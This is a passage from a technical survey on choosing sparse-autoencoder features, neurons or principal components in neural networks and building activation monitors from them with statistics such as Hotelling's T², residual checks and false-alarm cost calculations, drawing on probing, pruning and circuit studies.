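Zhang and colleagues also compared several ways of selecting SAE features for a labelled concept. Their detector is simpler than a linear probe and reports the concept only when all the chosen features fire. Adding a feature can remove false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss true cases.

They used two artificial data sets made of clusters of points in a plane, and two real ones. Imagenette contains photographs in ten classes, and the Yelp data contain sentences from reviews with one to five stars. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of an image model for Imagenette and a text-embedding model for Yelp.

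Combining features sometimes helped a lot. In one ReLU SAE, the simplest design, five features raised the F1 score for tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star sentences, three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. The best ReLU score came from more than one feature for thirteen of the fifteen real concepts, but the best score overall came from a single feature of a top-k SAE for twelve of the fifteen. The choice of SAE can therefore matter more than the number of features.

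| Data | Rules compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two artificial sets | Exhaustive search, forward selection, matching pursuit, ranking by F1 | Ranking came very close to exhaustive search's best F1 but needed more features |
| Imagenette and Yelp, ReLU SAEs | Forward selection, L1-style regression, ranking by F1, two rankings based on recall | Ranking by F1 needed the fewest features for a similar score |
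| Imagenette and Yelp, top-k SAEs | The same five | Regression needed the fewest features, while ranking by F1 generally reached the highest score |

Matching pursuit is closely related to forward selection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking by F1 is close to optimal, but they show each rule's scores only in plots. The evidence from exhaustive search is also narrow, because it comes from artificial points with two coordinates and SAEs with at most 16 features per coordinate. Ranking could come close to the best choice among 32 features and still do badly with 16,000.

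The result may not carry over to linear probes either. A detector that requires every feature to fire can't subtract one reading from another, so it could never use a pair like A and B. Ranking therefore has fewer useful combinations to miss than it would with a linear probe. It can still select several features that admit the same false alarms, which may be why it needed more features than exhaustive search.

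### SAE features against the whole layer

On Imagenette, a linear classifier using the original image vectors reached an F1 of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best feature combinations from top-k SAEs and 0.752 for those from ReLU SAEs. Zhang and colleagues trained and scored the classifier on the same images, which biases the comparison in its favour. But a larger study with held-out test data found a similar result for SAE features in language models.

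Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from sentiment to whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, reading the last token of each text. Their SAE probes selected 16 or 128 features by the difference in class means and then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The alternatives used the whole activation vector:

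- logistic regression
- logistic regression on up to 100 leading PCs
- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Among the alternatives, plain logistic regression scored highest on the most tasks, so restricting the probe to the leading PCs usually didn't help. We would expect this if useful signals can have low variance.

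Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a user who picks one method per task by its validation score, and they measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. Reporting the best test score among all methods would have favored whichever side had more methods. With plenty of balanced data, the user would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average.

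The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, because a probe that uses a short list of meaningful features should overfit less. But SAE probes did not improve results on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

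SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, a single feature used to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. An accurate label, such as "mentions of living rooms", would not have revealed this limit.

An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes on one data set, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of a similar advantage to a weak comparison. Taking each feature's highest value across all the tokens, instead of its value on the last one, raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the alternatives from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the alternatives still used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

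The study doesn't rule out better SAE probes. Selecting features by the difference in class means can miss useful combinations of features, and the researchers acknowledge that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

Delisle and Tan's experiments from 2026 show how much accuracy a list of twenty features gives up. They chose features by mutual information, averaged each one over up to 64 tokens and compared the results with a probe that read every coordinate of the layer. These are average accuracies over the four data sets:

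| Readings | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First PC | 38.2% | 39.7% | 38.7% | 38.4% |
| 20 random SAE features | 47.8% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 45.5% |
| 1 selected feature | 59.1% | 59.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| 20 selected features | 75.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% | 79.4% |
| 100 selected features | 79.0% | 83.9% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| All coordinates | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |

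Twenty selected features come within 5 to 7 percentage points of the full probe and beat twenty random features by about 30 points. Since mutual information scores each feature separately, a selection rule that avoids duplicates might do better. The table has no row for twenty PCs, so it doesn't show whether twenty features predict these labels better than twenty PCs.

Retraining the SAEs with the first PC removed changed accuracy with twenty features by less than one point on average in each model. The features that track the first PC apparently have little effect when labels guide the selection.

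The probe on the whole layer is the better choice if only one known property matters, because it is more accurate and its output is also just one number. A short list of features is worth the loss of accuracy if a person needs to see what the prediction depends on.

Kantamneni and colleagues found some value in selecting features that predict a known property. In a task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. They then discovered that the ChatGPT texts in the data set were more likely to end in a full stop. They could have found this flaw without an SAE, because their ordinary logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Existing feature labels make the check faster if they are correct, but one feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of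 0.989 had a label about the names of researchers.

### Features that match the labels by chance

With tens of thousands of candidates, some features will fit the labels by luck. Suppose someone labels 100 passages, half of them French, and a feature fires on five of the passages for reasons unrelated to language. The probability that all five are French is 2.8%. Among 10,000 such features, about 280 would fire only on French passages and so look like French detectors.

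Testing on new labelled passages rules out most of these. If each of the 280 features again fired on five of 100 passages, only about eight would pass. The new passages must play no part in the selection, because features could then match them by luck too. When there are too few labels to set some aside, researchers can use all of them for selection and apply a statistical correction to limit the number of false finds.

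The knockoff method does this by giving every real feature an artificial rival. The method aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that have no real association with the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to SAE features in these steps:

1. Generate a knockoff of each feature without looking at the labels. The knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another as the real features have, and swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
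2. Train one logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the real features and all the knockoffs.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute weight of the real feature minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
4. Select every feature with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate. A feature that adds no information about the label beyond the other features is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features with strongly negative W therefore estimates how many such features have strongly positive W. The extra 1 raises the estimate enough for the proof to hold with a limited number of examples.

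With q = 0.1, the rule selects either no features or at least ten, because the fraction is 1 divided by the number selected even when no W is negative. It can select twenty only if at most one feature has W at or below −t.

Enkhbayar tested the method on sentiment in film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and an SAE with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-70M. The method needs a good estimate of the covariances among the features, so he first kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158.

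Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious, but his method can't establish that about the rest. It limits false discoveries but not the number of useful features it misses, and an L1 penalty often gives weight to only one of several features that carry the same information. He also reports that the selected features' W averaged 5.4 times the typical size of W among the rest, but selecting features for their high W would produce such a gap even if the method worked badly.

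The guarantee requires each feature to be interchangeable with its knockoff, and these are not. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariances as the features. Real SAE features are often exactly zero and never negative, while these knockoffs are almost never zero and can be negative. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be higher than 10%.

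His construction may also make the method less sensitive. The covariance between each feature and its knockoff is the feature's variance minus a number s, which is the same for all features and at most about twice the smallest feature variance. If the smallest variance is 0.05, s is at most about 0.1, so a feature with a variance of 2 has a correlation of at least 0.95 with its knockoff. The two are then nearly interchangeable in the regression, so a useful feature may not score clearly higher than its knockoff.

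The experiment used one random seed, and new knockoffs could produce a different list. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to train it, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the classifier would be on new reviews. The initial filter kept only the most active features, less than 2% of the dictionary, and would probably have removed a feature that signals something rare.

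Even a perfect knockoff test would not have ruled out the punctuation feature from the ChatGPT task, because that feature really was associated with the labels in that data set. More examples from the same source would only have confirmed the association. Testing on texts from another source, in which human and machine writing end the same way, would have exposed the problem.

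## Selecting features that preserve the model's output

Another aim of monitoring is to track the information the network uses. A feature is then worth monitoring if removing it would change what later layers compute. Selecting features this way requires no labels for what they represent, but it does require the weights that connect the layer to the rest of the network.

### Variance that doesn't reach the output

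A neuron affects the next layer only through its outgoing weights. A neuron with variance 100 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds 1 unit of variance to the input of the neuron it feeds, while a neuron with variance 1 and a weight of 5 adds 25.

Signals can also cancel. In the four-neuron toy matrix, A and B hold 14 of the 16 units of variance. Suppose the next layer has one neuron, and its input is A − B + 2D. A and B mostly rise and fall together, so their difference has a variance of only 2, while 2D has a variance of 4. The input's total variance is 6:

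| Kept | Variance retained in the layer (of 16) | Variance recovered in the next layer's input (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| First PC | 13.35 | 0.66 |
| A and B | 15 | 2 |
| A and D | 14 | 5 |
| C and D | 3 | 5 |

The first principal component is close to the sum of A and B, and the subtraction removes most of that sum. C and D retain less than a fifth of the layer's variance, but they predict the next layer's input as well as any other pair.

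Later computations can also remove variance. If a neuron outputs zero for every negative input, variation below zero has no effect on anything later. In the last layer of a language model, adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the probabilities, so a direction that does only this has no effect however much it varies. GPT-2's dominant first PC is a partial example, since replacing it with its average at each text position did not change the prediction error.

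### Keeping k neurons and refitting the next layer

Engineers who prune networks, removing neurons to make them smaller and faster, have turned this aim into a selection problem. In 2022, El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien, in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, proposed keeping k neurons in a layer and choosing new weights for the next layer, so that the next layer's input changes as little as possible:

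minimise ‖XW − X_S W̃‖² over sets S of k neurons and new weights W̃

X is the activation matrix, W contains the original weights into the next layer, and X_S contains only the kept columns of X. The new weights use the kept neurons to compensate for the dropped ones, as in the small classifiers that Chau and colleagues shrank.

This is column subset selection from a separate pool, with the neurons as candidates and XW as the target. The greedy program for dictionary features therefore works here with one change: the covariances between the next layer's inputs and the candidates replace those between neurons and candidates. Dictionary features can serve as candidates too. The same upper limit applies, so no k readings can recover more of XW than its first k PCs do.

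For any set S, the best new weights come from the same regression as before. The program predicts every neuron from the kept ones and passes the predictions through W. The new objective changes only which set is best.

El Halabi and colleagues prove that this objective is weakly submodular, meaning that its submodularity ratio γ is above zero. Greedy selection of k neurons therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the objective value of the best k neurons. Their lower bound on γ is the smallest value of ‖Xz‖² divided by the largest, taken over weight vectors z of length 1 that use only a limited number of neurons. This bound is above zero if every set of 2k columns of X is linearly independent, which is likely when there are more training examples than neurons.

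A language model layer can easily provide enough tokens, but a ratio above zero may still be too small to guarantee much, and computing the bound exactly is NP-hard. The condition fails in some convolutional layers because overlapping image patches make columns redundant. In those layers, independence held only for selections of about 1% of the channels or fewer. The method still worked well there, which suggests the bound is pessimistic.

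A further result bounds the squared error at e^(−γk/n) times the total, where k is the number of neurons kept and n is the number in the layer. The bound falls exponentially with k, but it is too loose to help in judging a dashboard. With γ = 1, it allows an error of 98% for 20 neurons out of 1,000, and 37% even when all 1,000 are kept and the true error is zero.

The objective also measures error only at the next layer. If the remaining layers can magnify a change in their input by at most a factor L, the squared change in the final output is at most L² times the squared error, but L can be very large in a deep network. The objective also gives equal weight to every unit of variance in the next layer's input, including variance that the layer after that will discard.

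In a transformer, the method applies most naturally inside an MLP block, where W is the matrix that maps the neurons' activations to the block's output. It fits the residual stream less well, because every later block applies its own weights to the stream.

### What the pruning experiments found

El Halabi and colleagues tested the method on three small image classifiers: LeNet on handwritten digits, and ResNet56 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10. They selected neurons or channels using 512 training images, about 1% of the data, without using labels or retraining the networks afterwards. The best version went through the layers from first to last and was designed to reproduce the original network's values at each layer from the already pruned activations.

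On LeNet, greedy selection beat every other method at all the compression levels tested. Two simpler methods rank neurons, one by the size of their weights and the other by activation times gradient, which estimates a neuron's effect on the loss. When they also used refitted weights, these rankings matched greedy selection on VGG11 and nearly matched it on ResNet56 except at very high compression. Refitting substantially improved almost every method and, as in Chau and colleagues' experiments, often mattered more than careful selection.

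These results are now mainly of historical interest for pruning, since they come from small networks. ResNet56's layers have at most 64 channels, so keeping twenty of them is a much milder cut than keeping twenty of several thousand neurons. The results are also limited evidence about how the original network did the task. If a pruned network keeps its accuracy, the kept neurons carry enough information to do the task with new weights, but this doesn't show that the original network did the task with those neurons. For example, if the original network averaged two copies of a signal, pruning could keep one copy and double its weight. The kept neuron would be a good measure of the signal, but it wouldn't have been solely responsible for the original output, because the other copy contributed equally and could have been kept instead.

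A monitor mostly needs the weaker claim. It leaves the network as it is and only has to track what the next layer receives.

### Ranking neurons one at a time

A common alternative to joint selection is to ablate each neuron separately, by replacing its activation with zero or its average, and keep the neurons whose ablation does the most damage. This fails when neurons are redundant.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are exact copies of each other, neuron 3 is independent of them, and all three have variance 1. If the next layer's input is 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.5 × neuron 2 + 0.1 × neuron 3, its variance is 1.01.

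| | Error after removing it alone and refitting | Variance recovered by keeping it alone (of 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Removing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 does no damage, because its weight shifts to the other copy. Ablation therefore scores both at zero and ranks neuron 3 first, although neuron 3 alone recovers only 1% of the variance. Greedy selection picks neuron 1 or 2, which drops the other's score to zero, and then adds neuron 3. Backward elimination also works, because removing one copy raises the other's score to 1.

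Without refitting, removing one copy leaves an error of 0.25, so the ranking looks sensible in this example. But the copies can score zero even without refitting. Suppose each copy is 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere, and a later neuron computes their sum, capped at 1. On French text the sum is 2, so removing either copy leaves the neuron's output at 1.

Gradients can have the same problem. At a sum of 2, small changes to either copy don't affect the output, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients can fix this by averaging the gradient while moving from one input to another. If both copies rise together from 0 to 1, their sum reaches the cap halfway, and each copy gets a credit of 0.5. If the method moves each copy separately while holding the other at 1, both still get zero.

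Ablating features one at a time can also overstate a feature's importance. When two features partly cancel each other, deleting either one alone damages the model's output more than deleting both. This is how irreproducible features came to rank as the most important in some SAEs.

### Small circuits of neurons

Researchers who study language models often look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that produces a particular behaviour. Many assumed that neurons were too tangled for this and used dictionary features instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

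Their data had four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which "have" should follow, paired with a version whose subject is singular. For each template they used 300 pairs to choose the circuit and 40 to test it. The measure m was the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the verb with the wrong number. They then replaced every candidate outside the circuit with its average activation and computed

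faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A faithful circuit scores close to 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

Circuits built from activations inside the MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the blocks' outputs. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output coordinates as the neurons, which made neurons look worse than they are.

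Circuits selected with integrated gradients still had to be somewhat larger when built from neurons than from SAE features. RelP closed this gap. This method runs the network normally but treats its nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when computing gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests. Neurons also came close to SAE features in two Gemma 2 models.

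Two hundred is very few for a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons, but the count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. The sentences also follow fixed templates, so ordinary text might require more units. Arora and colleagues ranked the units one by one, so selecting them jointly might give a smaller set.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. One of the top neurons had an automatically generated label about the Portuguese word "podem", but the researchers read its examples and found that it responds to plural subjects in English. In a second experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer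 for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some neurons have the roles their group names suggest, but the other 234 remain unexplained. The researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether the same neurons matter on every example

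A fixed dashboard needs neurons that matter across many inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured whether neurons do so in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions.

For every example, they took the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples. They did this for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for single MLP neurons, using both a form of integrated gradients and RelP:

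| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234–1,188 | 229,376–350,208 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses from ablating the other tasks' circuits. Large components recur across examples, but they are also much the same across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Displaying such components would show little about which task the model is doing.

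Neurons have the opposite problem. The ones that recur are specific to their task, and ablating them typically does far more damage than ablating the same number of random neurons. But they make up only about 4% of the top-scoring tenth of neurons on any one example. That is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, since a tenth of a model's neurons is 23,000 to 35,000. Ablating the recurring neurons also doesn't always do damage. In indirect object identification, for example, where the model must work out which of two people received something, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

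Li and Subramani tested SAE features in only one model, Gemma-2-2B. The features were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about equally specific, so they did not solve this problem.

Part of the inconsistency may come from redundancy. If ten neurons carry the same signal, small differences between examples could determine which of them score highly, even though monitoring any one of them would be enough for every example. A set of units chosen jointly could therefore be more stable than these figures suggest. The study ranked units separately, so it didn't test this.

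The choice of attribution method also affects which neurons and components are selected. For the same task, the two methods produced neuron circuits with an overlap of only 0.16 (neurons in both circuits divided by neurons in either). The component circuits overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between different tasks' circuits under integrated gradients alone. Someone who selects readings by attribution should therefore run at least two methods and check the final list by ablating everything on it together.

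### Versions of PCA that take the output into account

PCA can also be changed to favour directions that affect the output. Principal relevant component analysis, which Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, introduced for image classifiers, combines each activation vector a with a second vector c. Each entry of c measures how strongly the score for a class responds to one neuron on that image. The method looks for perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U, that maximise the average of

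(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)

The solution is the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. If c equals a, this is PCA without centring. A high-variance direction contributes nothing to the sum if the class score doesn't respond to it.

To test the method, the researchers kept one direction in a layer and used it to rank patches of the image by relevance. They then removed the patches in that order and tracked the class score. A good direction makes the score fall quickly, so lower numbers are better:

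| Kept in the layer | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant single channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PC | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First principal relevant component | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Everything | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

In NFNet-F0, the first PC did worse than a random direction, which clearly shows that a high-variance direction can have little effect on the output. A single channel beat the first PC in two of the six settings that Chormai and colleagues tried. The new method came first among the single directions in all six, though in ResNet18 its lead over the first PC and the single channel is within the margin of error. However, the method's components still mix all the channels, and each set applies to one class, so a monitor would need a separate set for every class.

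The local interaction basis works without choosing a class. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, build it from the last layer backwards:

1. Run PCA on a layer, drop the directions with almost no variance, and scale the others to variance 1.
2. On every input, compute the Jacobian, the table of how much each feature of the next layer changes when each of these directions changes.
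3. Stack the Jacobians and find their singular vectors, which are the directions with the largest combined effect on the next layer.
4. Drop the directions with almost no effect, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

Scaling to variance 1 means that a direction no longer ranks highly just because it varies a lot.

This worked fairly well in small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the middle layers had about 14 irrelevant directions among the PCs and 3 in the new basis. In small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis put the difference between animals and vehicles into one direction, while PCA spread it over several. In one classifier, that direction alone separated the two almost as well as the whole network, with an AUC of 0.932 against 0.946. When the researchers set it to its average value for the correct category, the network's accuracy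 rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of that direction.

The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked the position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Overall, the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, and the connections between layers remained dense. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method's central assumption, which allows a layer no more features than it has dimensions, is wrong for language models. That would fit the superposition hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

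Weighting by effect could still be useful for choosing from a larger pool, such as an SAE's dictionary. If a reconstruction misses the true activation vector by a small error δ, the output changes by about Jδ, where J here is the Jacobian from the layer to the output. When the errors are unrelated to J, the average squared change is about the average of δᵀMδ, where M is the average of JᵀJ. Multiplying the activation matrix by the square root of M before running greedy selection would therefore select neurons or features by their estimated effect on the output. Neither study tests this. The approximation holds only for small errors, and a reconstruction from twenty readings will usually leave large ones, so anyone who tries this should substitute the reconstruction into the network and measure how much the output changes.

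## Running a monitor on the selected features

To turn selected features into a monitor, an engineer must record how they behave on ordinary inputs and decide how far they may deviate from that behavior before a program raises an alarm. Engineers who monitor industrial processes with principal components do the same, and most of their methods also apply to selected features.

### Recording normal behaviour

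The program runs the network on a large sample of ordinary inputs and stores the k readings for each. These records give each feature's average and usual range, and the covariances between features. The simplest alarm goes off when a feature exceeds its upper limit, such as the 99.9th percentile of its recorded values. A neuron's value can also be unusually low, so neurons may need a lower limit too.

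Events that should trigger an alarm don't belong in the sample used to set the limit. If 2% of the recorded texts contained such an event and had the highest readings, about half of the events would fall below a limit at the 99th percentile.

The program should set limits for whole texts from the highest reading in each text, not from readings on individual tokens. If a feature passes its limit on 0.1% of tokens, and tokens behave independently, it has a 39% chance of passing that limit at least once in a text of 500 tokens.

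### Distance and residual

Separate limits miss unusual combinations, such as two features that normally rise together moving in opposite directions. Process engineers catch these with Hotelling's T-squared, and they add a second statistic, the squared prediction error (SPE), for changes that the PCs don't capture. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024), a paper on monitoring physical structures, raises an alarm if either one passes its limit. For r PCs with readings tᵢ and normal variances λᵢ,

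T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is its reconstruction from the r retained PCs. T² measures how far an input lies from the average along those PCs, relative to their normal variation. SPE measures how much of the input lies outside them.

For selected features, let z be the k readings, μ their recorded averages and Σ_S their covariance matrix. The counterparts are

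T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (z − μ)

residual = ‖x − x̂(z)‖²

where x̂(z) is the regression's prediction of the whole layer from the k readings. PCs are uncorrelated, so for them the first formula reduces to the simple sum. On the data used to fit the regression, the average residual is exactly the variance that the selected set fails to retain.

Textbook limits for T² assume normally distributed readings, as does the F-distribution limit in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012). That assumption would fail badly for sparse dictionary features. If a feature is zero on 99.5% of tokens and has the same positive value on the rest, each firing is 14 standard deviations above the average and adds 199 to T². With twenty such features, independent of one another, the textbook limit for a 0.5% false-alarm rate is about 40, so every firing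 would raise an alarm, and 9.5% of ordinary tokens would trigger one.

Setting the alarm limits at percentiles of the recorded statistics avoids the assumption. *funcharts* (2022), which presents software for such monitoring, does this and gives each of the two statistics half of the allowed false-alarm rate. T² still gives a lot of weight to any firing of a rare feature, so a separate limit on each feature may be easier to work with.

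### A shift outside the chosen set

Suppose a monitor reads neurons 1 and 2 of the three-neuron layer, where neuron 2 has correlation 0.6 with each of the others. The readings have a bell-shaped distribution, and all averages are zero. The regression predicts neuron 3 as 0.94 × neuron 2 − 0.56 × neuron 1. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each statistic, the limits are 10.6 for T² and 3.4 for the residual.

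| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | T² (limit 10.6) | Residual (limit 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 20 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

In the second row, each monitored neuron is two standard deviations from its average, so separate limits at 2.8 standard deviations would raise no alarm. T² raises one because the two neurons normally move together and here they don't. In the third row, only neuron 3 has risen. Both monitored neurons are at their averages, so T² is zero and only the residual shows the change.

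The residual is much less sensitive in a large layer. Suppose the part that the selected features don't predict has variance 1 in each of 1,000 independent directions. The residual then averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds only 25. The shift would have to be about 11 standard deviations to exceed a 0.5% limit half the time, but a monitor on that direction alone would detect a much smaller one. Massive activations make this worse, so the residual check should leave out the first PC where it dominates the variance.

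Neither statistic measures harm. Both could rise on ordinary text in a language that was rare in the sample, and a dangerous request in familiar wording might not raise either one.

### Finding which feature moved

After a T² alarm, the program can calculate how much each feature contributed. Feature j's contribution is

(zⱼ − μⱼ) × [Σ_S⁻¹(z − μ)]ⱼ

The contributions add up to T². In the second row of the table, both neurons contribute 10. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) uses normal records to set a separate limit for each contribution, because the same value can be ordinary for one variable and unusual for another.

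Interpreting an alarm takes an extra step with PCs. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) describes a procedure in which the engineer first finds the PC with an unusually high reading, then works out which of the original variables contributed to it. With selected features, a person can go straight from the alarm to a label, which is the main practical reason to use them even though they retain less variance.

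A residual alarm doesn't show which concept triggered it. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) breaks the residual down into a squared error for each variable, but in a network those variables are neurons, and many are polysemantic, so their errors can be hard to interpret. If an SAE is available, the program could compute all of its features on the flagged input and list the unmonitored ones that are unusually active. This takes little computation overall if alarms are rare.

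### What each reading costs

The table gives the multiplications per token for a layer of 2,300 neurons and a dictionary of 73,728 features:

| Step | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|
| Read 20 neurons | none |
| Compute 20 PCs | 46,000 |
| Compute 20 features of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE | 46,000 |
| Compute 20 features of a top-k SAE | 170 million |
| Compute T² from 20 readings | 420 |
| Compute the residual from 20 readings | 48,000 |

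To monitor twenty neurons, the program only has to copy their values, because the network has already computed them. Each ReLU or JumpReLU feature depends only on its own row of encoder weights, so the program can skip the other 73,708 rows. A top-k SAE needs the full encoder, because it compares all the features to determine which are active. Gemma-2-2B performs more than two billion multiplications per token, and even the full encoder adds less than a tenth of that.

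The residual check needs the whole activation vector, so a monitor that otherwise reads only selected neurons loses much of its efficiency advantage when it adds this check. One compromise is to compute the residual on one input in a hundred, which would still detect a lasting change in the inputs but miss most single events.

### False alarms over a million inputs

Suppose a monitor reads 20 independent features on each of a million inputs, 100 of which contain a real event. Suppose also that it catches 90 of those 100 whatever the limit. This assumption favors stricter limits, which usually miss more events.

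| False-alarm rate per feature | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 182,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 19,800 | 0.5% |
| 0.005% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.00005% | 10 | 90% |

Even with a strict limit of 0.1% false alarms per feature, a monitor on twenty independent features falsely flags almost 20,000 of every million normal inputs. Correlated features produce fewer false alarms because they tend to pass their limits on the same inputs. If all twenty always passed their limits together, the monitor would falsely flag only 1,000.

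The last row requires a limit that each feature exceeds only once in two million ordinary inputs, and a sample of a million is too small to estimate that limit reliably. Even if the whole monitor raises no alarms on a million ordinary inputs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as three per million, at 95% confidence.

The best limit depends on what mistakes cost. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, calculates the expected cost per input as

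p × (1 − d) × M + (1 − p) × f × A

where p is the share of inputs with an event, d the share of events the monitor catches, f the false-alarm rate, M the cost of a missed event and A the cost of checking a false alarm. In his invented customer-service example, M is $50 and A is $0.42. With those costs and 100 events per million inputs, catching 90 events saves $4,500. Checking 19,800 false alarms costs about $8,300, so the monitor loses money, but checking 1,000 costs only $420.

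### An early monitor for hardware faults

In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) built a monitor for image networks that followed most of these steps. It checked for corrupted images and flipped bits in the computer's memory, either of which can silently change a network's answer.

For each convolutional layer, the monitor summed each channel's activations over the image and took eleven percentiles of these sums. The lowest and highest values of each percentile on fault-free images served as its bounds. A small decision tree then used the distances between a new input's percentiles and these bounds to decide whether the input was faulty. A flipped bit typically moved the highest percentile a long way, while image noise moved many percentiles slightly.

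Most of the percentiles turned out to be redundant:

| Network | All percentiles: precision / recall | Reduced set | Reduced set: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo (Coco images) | 96.1% / 98.4% | 2 of 825 | 93.4% / 96.7% |
| RetinaNet (Coco images) | 96.9% / 98.0% | 2 of 781 | 96.5% / 98.2% |
| ResNet50 | 97.6% / 99.4% | 3 of 583 | 96.7% / 99.5% |
| AlexNet | 97.3% / 99.0% | 4 of 55 | 95.0% / 98.8% |

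The reduced monitors added 0.3–1.6% to the object detectors' running time, 10.7% to ResNet50's and 53.8% to AlexNet's. They still had to process whole layers, because a percentile depends on every channel.

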